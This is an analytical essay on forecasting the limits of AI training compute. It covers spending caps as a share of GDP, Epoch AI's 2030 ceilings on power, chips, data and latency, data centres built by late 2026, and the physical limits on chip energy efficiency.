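Fast growth in later years would make the investment more attractive, but competition would make it less so, since rivals with similar models would push prices down and leave most of the benefit with customers. A firm also has to consider what the extra spending would add. If a $50 billion run would probably succeed, there is little reason to pay for a $305 billion one. None of these numbers is known to within a factor of ten, so an optimist can justify spending far more than 1% of GDP and a sceptic almost nothing. In economic models such as *GATE* (2025), investment responds to expected returns instead of being capped.

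Cotra thought companies were more likely to spend below the rational amount than above it, because they might not be able to raise the money. If so, the cap depends more on how much they can raise than on how much it would be profitable to spend.

Financing has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Tom's Hardware, citing figures that the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings, reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. That averages about $180 billion per company, which is already within the range that she thought a company might borrow for a single project in 2040.

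The comparison is slightly unfair to her, because a data centre is a safer investment than a training run. A data centre can serve any customer and keeps some resale value if its owner's plans fail, whereas a training run produces a model that is worth very little if it performs poorly. I expect lenders would stop at a much smaller amount if the money were for one run.

Comparing the cost with company revenue gives a similar result. A company that could put 30% of its revenue into the cheaper project, which costs $610 billion, would need about $2 trillion of revenue if it paid in one year, or about $680 billion a year if it spread the cost over three. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* makes this objection more generally, arguing that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated, which might or might not happen.

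### A state-led project

A government could avoid the financing problem by paying for the project itself. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation. Berg and Ho worked out how much compute such a project could buy. They assume that the government pools American companies' compute and that annual investment matches, as a share of GDP, peak spending on the Manhattan Project (equivalent to $122 billion) or the Apollo program ($244 billion).

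Their first estimate assumes three years of spending at the Apollo figure, with 80% of the money going to hardware. They start from the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and assume performance per dollar improves 30% a year. They use all the chips for one 100-day run at 40% of their theoretical speed, with low-precision arithmetic that doubles throughput. This gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their second estimate extrapolates Nvidia's sales and the American share of them to get the equivalent of 27 million H100s, which gives 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

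Most of the gain comes from pooling the chips. In Berg and Ho's extrapolation, American buyers already spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, almost the same as the Apollo share of GDP. They estimate that putting existing compute under one organisation would by itself make the largest training run four to five times bigger.

The study is limited as evidence for a cap because Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and anyone setting a cap has to estimate whether a government would provide them. They also don't predict that the project will happen, and they warn that a sudden surge in demand could raise chip prices. The study is much more useful for showing what a given share of GDP buys.

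### One run or a stock of chips

An Apollo-sized project spending $244 billion a year for three years would spend $732 billion, or 2.4% of one year's GDP. Cotra's cap covers only the share of that spending used up by a single training run, since the project would still own the chips afterward. If chips last four years, a 100-day run uses 6.8% of their working life, so its share is about $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP, which is about a sixth of her cap.

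In general,

cost of run / GDP = (value of AI hardware / GDP) × (fraction used for the run) × (length of run / life of hardware)

Forecasters in the persuasion tournament broadly agreed that training runs of more than a few months are unwise, so the last factor is small. For a 100-day run to cost 1% of GDP, the hardware would have to be worth about 15% of GDP, or $4.5 trillion, even if one developer used all of it. That equals about two and a half years of investment at the share of GDP that railway investment reached at its peak.

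This overstates the requirement somewhat, because Cotra priced compute at cloud rental rates. She later estimated that big companies pay a third to a half as much. On that basis, a run that costs 1% of GDP at rental prices would need $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion of hardware, or 5% to 7% of GDP. Either way, a forecaster who takes 1% to be the price of the cluster, $305 billion, will assume a run several times too small.

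Cotra's cap compares a one-off cost with one year's GDP, whereas the historical figures are mostly annual rates. A developer could save up chips for several years and use them together, as in Berg and Ho's project, so an annual limit on investment does not translate directly into a limit on one training run.

### National or world GDP

Cotra also considered tying the cap to world GDP. A reader had pointed out that the spender would probably be a multinational company whose fortunes depend on the world economy. She replied that when she tried this, she wanted to lower the percentage, because coordination across the whole world would probably be weaker than within something the size of a nation. She kept national GDP because it had more reference points, but said she was quite uncertain about the choice.

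Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a compute-based forecast from 2023, sets its cap as a share of world GDP. It assigns an 80% chance that the ceiling on spending for the largest training run is between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world GDP, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The median is 0.14%, about $165 billion, which is roughly half of Cotra's cap. Her cap is equivalent to 0.26% of world GDP, at about the 63rd percentile of Epoch AI's distribution. Epoch AI calls the range tentative and offers no precedent for it, so it is better read as a statement of uncertainty than as a competing estimate.

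The model also combines two of the ways of applying a cap. Each simulated future draws its own limit, and spending approaches that limit along a curve:

spending = limit × (1 − e^(−trend / limit))

When the trend reaches the limit, actual spending is 63% of it.

Cotra caps training spending at 1% of US GDP. Using 1% of world GDP instead would raise the cap almost fourfold and delay the date when it binds by about four years, to 2046. The percentage and the base have to be chosen together, because applying a 1% figure from an American precedent to the world economy raises the cap without any new evidence.

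### Dollars or compute

A spending cap limits dollars, but capability depends on FLOP, and the number of FLOP a dollar buys can change by a large factor. In 2022 Cotra revised her estimate for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. Hadshar lists the reasons: newer chips were two to three times better value, large companies paid less than the rental price, and developers were using more of each chip's capacity. The 1% cap stayed the same, but each dollar under it now bought about ten times as much compute. A training run at the cap in 2042 uses about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP on her original price trend and about 2 × 10³² with the revised starting point.

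Prices also include the chip designer's profit. If a chip sells at a 75% gross margin, the buyer pays four times what it cost to make. A government that forced suppliers to sell at cost, or a developer that designed its own chips, could get up to four times the compute for the same money. At Cotra's two-year doubling time for spending, that equals four years of growth. A shortage has the opposite effect because buyers competing for a fixed number of chips drive up the price and get less compute per dollar.

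### Spending in 2026

The $725 billion that the four companies plan to spend in 2026 is almost exactly what Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized project would spend in three years. It is about 2.4% of US GDP and about 0.6% of world GDP. *GATE* puts spending on compute at about 0.1% of world output in the 2000s, although the two measures don't cover quite the same things.

This does not mean that developers have exceeded Cotra's cap. The $725 billion is total capital spending by four companies, including buildings, power equipment and ordinary cloud computing. Much of it is outside the United States, and the hardware will serve customers for years. Even if all of it were AI hardware and one developer used it for a single 100-day run, that run would account for about $50 billion, or 0.16% of GDP.

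The cost of the largest run of 2026 is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish it. Berg and Ho put xAI's Grok 3, the largest known run in mid-2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Their chip prices, spread over four years, imply about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so Grok 3's compute would have cost about $220 million. A run 3.6 times larger a year later, on chips that deliver 30% more FLOP per dollar, would cost about $600 million. These figures exclude staff, data and failed attempts.

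Other evidence points higher. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* repeats a 2024 prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that training a frontier model would cost about $1 billion that year and about $10 billion in the next generation. Anthropic's total compute spending sets a rough upper limit on the cost of a training run. At $40 billion a year, 100 days of that spending comes to $11 billion.

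A range of $600 million to $11 billion is 0.002% to 0.04% of US GDP. Cotra's cap is about 28 times the top of that range and about 500 times the bottom. If growing budgets and run lengths keep multiplying the cost of the largest run by about 2.7 a year, that cost would reach the cap between 2030 and 2033, around a decade earlier than her inputs imply.

Whether that growth can continue is disputed. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) found that investment in frontier compute had tripled every year on average, and suggested that trillion-dollar training runs might arrive by the end of the decade if the trend continued. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) states flatly that no one will spend $1 trillion, or 3.3% of US GDP, on a model by 2030. Tripling every year from $11 billion in 2026 gives about $890 billion in 2030, while tripling from $600 million gives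 only about $50 billion. The sceptical prediction looks safer for a single model, since a trillion-dollar run needs both the highest estimate of today's costs and four more years of uninterrupted growth. The same prediction for the whole industry would already look doubtful, since four companies plan to spend nearly $750 billion this year.

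## How large a training run could power, chips, data and latency allow?

In August 2024, Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated four limits other than money: power, chips, training data and latency (the minimum time each training step takes). Training compute was growing about 4x a year, and Epoch examined whether this could continue through 2030. For each input, it estimated how much one developer could get by 2030 and converted that amount into the largest possible training run, assuming runs last two to nine months.

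| Ceiling | Available to one run in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, single campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, distributed network | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The ranges are 80% intervals. An H100 equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, whichever chips provide it, and a token is a word or part of a word. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so even the lowest figure in the table is 500 times as large.

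### Power

The researchers first worked out how much power a run would need if the trend continued. They started from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 GPUs over 72 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling raise the total to about 1,700 watts per GPU, so the cluster needed 27 MW.

At 4.1x a year, training compute grows 5,000-fold in six years, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Power grows much less. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as many FLOP per watt by 2030, and a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers to double that again. It also expected runs to last three times as long, which spreads the same work over more days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24:

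27 MW × 5,000 / 24 ≈ 5.6 GW

The study rounds this up to 6 GW. At the time, all American data centres together drew about 20 GW on average, and even an aluminium smelter rarely needs much more than 1 GW.

Run length is the weakest of these inputs. The calculation assumes that it will triple from 72 days to about seven months. If the largest run of 2030 still took 72 days, the same arithmetic would put its power demand at 17 GW.

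The estimate for a single campus is based on what companies had already planned. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing a 5 GW campus called Stargate. A 5 GW campus could do about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, and would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹. Local grids make much larger sites unlikely. Northern Virginia, the biggest data-centre hub in the United States, had about 5 GW of connections spread over nearly 300 data centres, and might reach 10 GW by 2030. Legal disputes can also hold a site back. Two utilities tried to limit Amazon's nuclear contract to 300 MW, arguing that Amazon was avoiding its share of grid costs.

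A developer can get more power by splitting a run across several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. To estimate how much, Epoch AI projected the capacity of all American data centres and subtracted the part that other kinds of computing would use:

1. Total capacity grows 15% a year, from 40 GW to about 90 GW in 2030.
2. Capacity for everything except AI grows 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW.
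3. The remaining 30 GW is for AI.
4. The largest company holds 33% of that and uses 80% of its holding for one run, which is 26% of the total, or about 8 GW.

The 30 GW is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the growth rates. If total capacity grows 10% a year instead of 15%, 12 GW is left for AI, and if it grows 20% a year, 61 GW is left.

Communication between sites is a looser limit. Synchronising sites over an 11,000 km loop of fibre linking the main American hubs takes about 110 milliseconds, which would allow a 300-day run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The capacity of the links is more restrictive, as the study projects 4 to 20 petabits per second between each pair of sites, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

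Building new power stations would cost little compared with the chips. If developers paid for gas plants and fuel, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%, or by 40% with 2030 chips. Connecting the plants is harder, because projects waited an average of five years to join the American grid. The researchers therefore assumed that supply would grow no faster than utilities and analysts were already forecasting. Those forecasts are based on expected demand, so the ceiling is the power available without an unusual effort to get more.

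### Chips

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. In 2024 advanced packaging, a late production stage that joins the processor to its memory, limited output. So did the supply of the memory itself, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers had almost sold out until 2026. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 silicon wafers a month to about 34,000 during 2024, and then by 60% a year through 2026.

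From plans like these, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI processors made each year would grow by 30% to 100% annually. Each year's new chips would also be about 44% faster than the previous year's, so the computing power produced would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. In the median case, after subtracting the chips that go to competitors or are used to serve customers, one developer could put 100 million H100 equivalents into a single run and reach 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need only 16 to 20 million H100 equivalents.

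Wafer production did not limit the supply of AI chips in 2024. TSMC cuts about 28 H100 processors from each wafer, so 2 million H100s would use about 71,000 wafers, or 3% of the company's output on its two most advanced processes. That output depends on lithography machines, which print circuits onto the silicon, and the study expects it to grow 5% to 20% a year. If processor numbers grew 70% a year and wafers 12%, AI chips would take about 40% of the advanced wafers in 2030 and all of them two or three years later. Lithography could become the main limit on chip production soon after the period the study covers.

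The researchers also considered an extreme case in which TSMC devotes all its most advanced capacity to AI chips until 2030. This would raise the chip ceiling about tenfold, to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

### Data

The data ceiling depends on the Chinchilla rule, a research finding named after a DeepMind model, which says that a fixed compute budget goes furthest with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. With D tokens, the best model has D/20 parameters, so

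training compute = 6 × D × D/20 = 0.3 × D²

The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens.

Compute depends on the square of D, so errors in the data estimate become larger errors in the compute estimate. The study's 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than 3,000-fold in FLOP, by far the widest of the four limits. Much of the spread comes from images and video. The internet has roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and the researchers guessed that each image or second is worth 22 tokens of text, but considered anything from 2 to 290 plausible. The top of the range assumes a large stock of data, with 80% filtered out and the rest used ten times in training.

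The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which models generate for training other models. Epoch AI calculated that generating it might roughly double the cost of a run, and judged the evidence too mixed to include it. Epoch AI's later report, *AI in 2030*, gives synthetic data a larger role. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its R1 model to reason, and the training generated trillions of tokens. Such training needs far fewer than 20 human-written tokens per parameter, so the formula above sets too low a limit on it. *AI in 2030* predicts that developers could use up public text before 2027 but that data will not stop compute growing through 2030. This ceiling therefore deserves less weight than the other three, at least for skills such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

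### The latency wall

Each training step processes a batch of tokens and then adjusts the model's parameters once. Chips can work on different parts of a batch at the same time, so larger batches let a developer use more chips. But a batch only gives an estimate of the best adjustment. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, the estimate is already so good that extra tokens barely improve it. The only efficient way to train on more data is then to take more steps, one after another.

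Each step also has a minimum duration. The calculation passes through every layer of the model and back again, and each layer takes a little time even with unlimited chips, because the chips must finish their sums and exchange results. So

training time ≥ number of steps × number of layers × minimum time per layer

This lower limit is the latency wall. On 2024 hardware, one matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds, of which 9.2 are communication. A layer needs eight multiplications, four in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, which comes to about 110 microseconds.

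Epoch AI's example rounds this to 120 microseconds. Its model has 700 trillion parameters and roughly 900 layers, so a step takes at least 0.11 seconds. The Chinchilla rule calls for 14 quadrillion training tokens, which takes about 230 million steps with batches of 60 million tokens, rumoured to be GPT-4's largest. Run one after another, the steps take a little over nine months. The run uses 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, and a larger model could not finish in the time allowed.

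That example counts only communication inside one server. When chips in different servers must exchange results after every multiplication, the delay rises to about 400 microseconds per layer and the largest possible run shrinks to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. However, the critical batch size probably grows with the model. If it grows with the cube root of the number of parameters, the latency limit rises by about a factor of ten. Larger servers or more direct links between chips would also raise it. A limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP is high enough that it hardly affects forecasts for 2030.

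### Which ceiling binds first

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, so training compute could keep growing 4x a year until then. It expected power to limit runs first, followed by chips. The median chip projection was 100 million H100 equivalents, which would need about 42 GW even at four times the H100's efficiency. That is about five times the 8 GW that one developer could expect to get.

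The word "likely" is a little strong for the study's own ranges. The power range is centred on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so there is a roughly even chance that power would allow a run that large. If all four ranges are independent lognormal distributions, the chance that every ceiling is above 2 × 10²⁹ is about one in three, and the median of the lowest ceiling is about 10²⁹. Epoch AI's model reduces this gap by correlating some inputs, including growth in power capacity and growth in chip production (rank correlation 0.5). The best defence of "likely" is that the supply estimates are deliberately cautious.

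The order of the ceilings is also specific to the United States, because the power estimate covers only American supply. In China, chips are probably a tighter limit than power. Chinese companies added more than a terawatt of generating capacity in a decade, but according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), they struggle to make AI chips because they cannot produce or import crucial lithography machines. The paper estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%.

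### Later projections for 2030

Three later projections put the power for the largest run or cluster of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, starts from runs of about 100 MW in early 2025. In its projection, training compute grows 4.2x a year, hardware efficiency improves 33% to 52% a year, and runs get 10% to 20% longer each year. Dividing compute growth by the gains in efficiency and run length gives power growth of about 2.6x a year. A Monte Carlo simulation gives a range of 2.2x to 2.9x, or 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

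*Trends in AI Supercomputers* instead extends growth rates from a dataset of 500 machines. The number of chips in the leading cluster grows 1.6x a year, its power 2.0x and its hardware cost 1.9x. At those rates, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, draw 9 GW and cost $200 billion in hardware, plus about $90 billion for the buildings and power equipment. Its chips would be between 1% and 27% of one year's world production, a wide range because the paper allows annual production in 2030 to be anywhere from 7.4 million to 144 million chips.

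The third projection, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, was commissioned by Google DeepMind and extrapolates to a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP using about 10 GW. That is half the compute of the 2024 study's run at nearly twice the power, mostly because the run is shorter. At the 2024 study's chip efficiency, a 10 GW cluster does 10²⁹ FLOP in about two months, which is how long recent frontier training runs have taken, according to *AI in 2030*.

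These projections rely on overlapping data and similar trends, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also estimate how much power developers will want, and EPRI states that it does not model supply limits in detail, so using 16 GW as a cap would treat a demand forecast as a ceiling. The projections can still be compared with supply. EPRI expects American AI data centres to have more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030, up from 5 GW in 2025. One developer using 26% of 50 GW would have 13 GW, enough for most of EPRI's range for a single run.

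### What companies had built by late 2026

By November 2026, one site had passed 1 GW, the low end of the 2024 study's range for a single campus in 2030. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first, with 1,037 MW in operation. Colossus 2 has 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene has 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment, and cooling and other overheads would add about a fifth.

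The site also exceeds the later projection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected that the leading cluster would need 600 MW in June 2026 and 1 GW in June 2027, which implies about 740 MW in November 2026. New Carlisle has 40% more power than that, before counting cooling. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre can hold several separate clusters. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only about 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, so larger sites may be missing, although the researchers look for the biggest sites first.

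Power at the largest site would have to grow by slightly less than 50% a year to reach the study's upper figure of 5 GW by the end of 2030. Epoch AI finds that computing capacity at the largest site doubles every seven months, which is 3.3x a year. Allowing for more efficient chips, power is growing at well over 2x a year. The 5 GW upper limit now looks too low, although sites of that size will strain local grids much more than today's do. Companies can reduce the wait for a grid connection by generating their own electricity, as xAI did with gas generators at its first Colossus site in Memphis while it waited for more grid power.

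Chip production has grown about as fast as the study expected, with computing power sold rising 2.5x a year against a projected range of 1.9x to 2.9x. So packaging and memory have limited output, but they have not pushed its growth below the forecast. The total stock may have grown faster. The study estimated it at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of 2024. *Largest AI Data Center*, apparently a copy of an Epoch AI analysis, gives 20.2 million sold through 2025, which implies growth of 2.4x to 3.7x a year. If the stock then grew 2.3x a year, it would reach about 570 million by the end of 2029. A 26% share would be almost 150 million, about 50% more than the study's median.

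The same figure suggests that AI data centres already use more power than the study projected. If every chip were as efficient as Nvidia's newer B200, each H100 equivalent would need about 1,050 watts, and 20.2 million would need about 21 GW. Estimates of the American share range from half to three-quarters, so the United States would have 10 to 16 GW of AI capacity. The study's growth rate gives only about 7 GW for early 2026. The check is rough because some of the chips may not be running yet, but it suggests that the projection of 30 GW for 2030 was too low and EPRI's 50 GW is more realistic.

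A training run on trend could now fill the largest site. If New Carlisle's chips were as efficient as the B200 and ran at 40% of their theoretical speed, the site could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days with 16-bit numbers. EPRI puts Grok 3, released in February 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth of 4.2x a year from that point gives about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP by February 2026 and 5 × 10²⁷ by November. The range of 2 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁶ extrapolated earlier from GPT-3 and PaLM is therefore too low for 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from late 2025, the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s if trends held. At B200 efficiency, that much computing would draw about 2.6 GW, more than the 1 to 2 GW that EPRI projects for 2028.

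### How much of the supply one run can use

The power and chip ceilings both assume that one run can use 26% of the available supply, which is 33% multiplied by 80%. The 33% is Google's estimated share of the world's AI chips at the start of 2024, with a range of 20% to 50%. The 80% is the share of a developer's compute that would go to training if its training compute grew 4x a year and serving last year's model this year took as much compute as training it had.

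Developers have not divided their compute that way. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds that inference (running finished models) takes 60% to 80% of compute at large developers. Inference is unlikely to crowd out training altogether, because a better-trained model needs less compute to give an equally good answer. OpenAI reportedly planned to spend $3 billion on training, $2 billion on inference and $1 billion on research in 2024. Epoch AI's summary of the EPRI work divides AI power about equally between training, experiments and inference. On that split, a company with a third of the supply could use only 11% of the total for all its training runs combined. This lowers the power for one run from 8 GW to about 3 GW if the total is the original 30 GW. With EPRI's 50 GW, one run could get 5.5 GW, close to the 6 GW in the 2024 study. That study seems to have underestimated supply and overestimated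 the share one run would get, and the two errors roughly cancel.

A ceiling, though, should use the largest share a developer could commit, and 26% is reasonable for a company willing to delay experiments and limit its customers' use for a few months. The share should be much lower in a forecast of what developers will actually do. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power while it is running.

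That share will have to rise if the trend continues, because training compute grows about 4.2x a year and the world's installed AI computing power grows only about 2.3x. How much it rises depends on how long runs last. The table starts from two-month runs that use 2.5% of installed computing power and extends both trends for five years.

| Yearly growth in run length | Run length after five years | Share of world AI computing power |
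|---|---|---|
| 40% | 11 months | 9% |
| 15% | 4 months | 25% |
| None | 2 months | 51% |

If runs stay at two months, the share passes 26% in about four years, and after five it is larger than any single developer is likely to hold. If runs grow 40% longer each year, the share stays manageable, but run length approaches 14 to 15 months. Beyond that, according to research that EPRI cites, a rival could start later with better chips and algorithms and overtake them. EPRI expects run length to grow 10% to 20% a year, which would put the share close to 26% in 2030. The forecast that compute can keep growing 4x a year until 2030 therefore depends on longer runs as well as more power and chips. A forecaster who expects runs to stay at two months should predict that compute growth will slow before 2030, even if suppliers deliver everything in the study.

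## How far is computing hardware from its physical limits?

The power projections for 2030 all assume that chips will do more arithmetic per joule of energy. If this efficiency stopped improving, any increase in training compute would need a proportional increase in electricity. Physics sets several limits on computation per joule, and chips could reach the limit in the 2030s or the 2080s, depending on which one a forecaster uses.

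### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. Resetting a bit to zero turns two possible states into one. This lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much as heat. At temperature T,

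energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes an energy of at least Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2. At room temperature (300 kelvin), this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Markov's 2014 review in Nature, *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that an experiment confirmed the principle in 2012.

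Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because its results hold less information than its inputs. For example, a sum of 5 could come from 2 and 3 or from 1 and 4.

Nvidia's H100 draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so each FLOP uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is enough energy to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. The gap to this limit depends on how many bits a FLOP has to erase. Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses about 10. A FLOP that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more.

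A real multiplier discards many more intermediate results. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors. Typically a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at a time, which gives about 500 switches per FLOP. A floor of 1,000 erasures per FLOP is therefore reasonable for circuits like today's.

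Estimates of how fast chips are approaching their physical limits differ. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling of GPU efficiency every 2.7 years, or 1.29x a year, while Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.40x. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* treats these rates as the same, although 40% a year means doubling in about two years. Its comparison of Nvidia's A100 (2020) and B200 (2024) implies about 1.32x a year.

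With 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the H100 uses 240,000 times the minimum energy, so

years to the floor = ln(240,000) / ln(1.29) ≈ 48

The table counts from 2022, when Nvidia released the H100.

| Erasures per FLOP | Floor reached at 1.29x a year | Floor reached at 1.40x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2088 | 2073 |
| 100 | 2079 | 2066 |
| 1,000 | 2070 | 2059 |
| 10,000 | 2061 | 2052 |
| 100,000 | 2052 | 2045 |

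A tenfold error in the number of erasures moves the date by only seven to nine years.

Chips that have to be reliable can't get that close to Landauer's minimum. An energy barrier of height E holds a transistor in its state, and thermal noise carries the transistor over that barrier with a probability of about e^(−E/kT), which is one half at Landauer's minimum. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second. If a tenth of them switch in each cycle and the chip may make only one thermal error a year, the barrier must be about 61 kT, or 89 times Landauer's minimum. At that energy per switch, a FLOP that takes 500 switches would use about 5,500 times less energy than it does on an H100. Hardware would reach that level in 2056 and 2048 at the two growth rates.

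Clocked processors have other unavoidable energy losses. *Thermodynamics of computations with absolute irreversibility, unidirectional transitions, and stochastic computation times* (Manzano, Kardeş and colleagues, 2023) derives bounds on the extra heat from any machine that repeats the same physical cycle, and illustrates them with simulations of very simple theoretical computers.

### Transistors and wires

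Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor). Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could become by adding up the energy that transistors and wires use:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes to reach a given voltage. Each time a chip sends a signal, it charges a wire and then throws the energy away as heat. The researchers looked for the lowest plausible value of each input, for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers:

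| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The low estimate for switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of them active. The high estimate assumes that all the transistors are active and that there are ten times as many, to include those that control the calculation.

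A Monte Carlo simulation over these ranges gives a central limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude. The researchers assume that the energy of an ideal multiplication grows with the square of the number's length, so they divide by 16 for 16-bit numbers. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. Ho and colleagues' online summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. At the two growth rates, chips would reach the central limit in 2043 and 2038.

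The 207-fold estimate depends on the conversion to 16 bits. On real chips, according to Epoch AI, halving the precision only doubles the throughput. By that rule an H100 would do about 5.7 × 10¹² 4-bit FLOP per joule, which leaves room for an 800-fold gain rather than a 207-fold one. The larger figure applies only if developers can train with 4-bit numbers. They can't reduce precision much further, since Epoch AI finds that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

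Voltage is the most contested input, and it matters a lot because energy rises with its square. Processors run at roughly 0.7 volts. Some research cited by Ho and colleagues finds an optimum near 0.2 volts, which would cut wire energy twelvefold, while other work puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve it. Below some voltage, a transistor no longer switches off properly and leaks current all the time. With the leaky transistors of an older design, an H100 would lose about 520 watts this way. Newer transistors, which wrap the control electrode around a fin of silicon, can reduce the loss to about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the limit.

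Wire length is the other doubtful input. Under the industry's 2022 roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, but the shortest wires in the range require a spacing of 2.5 nanometres. The optimistic half of the estimate therefore relies on much more shrinking than manufacturers plan. For this reason, I think the likely limit is somewhat below the central estimate.

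### Memory traffic and heat

The CMOS estimate counts only short wires inside the arithmetic unit, so it leaves out the energy used to fetch data. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic for a 16-bit FLOP takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The H100 uses 700 femtojoules per FLOP in total, so nearly four-fifths of its energy is used for something other than arithmetic.

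Reading one bit from main memory takes about 5,000 femtojoules, so reading a 16-bit number takes 80,000, as much energy as 530 FLOP. A chip has to reuse each number hundreds of times to keep memory from using more energy than arithmetic. If it fetches one number for every 1,000 FLOP, memory uses 80 femtojoules per FLOP, and the chip's energy efficiency could improve only about ninefold even if everything else used no energy. Larger on-chip memories and more efficient links to main memory would raise this limit, but without them Ho and colleagues' 207x is out of reach.

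The same problem occurs at the scale of a data centre, where GPUs use about 40% of the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the networking, cooling and other equipment didn't improve, even GPUs that used no power would cut the total by only about 40%.

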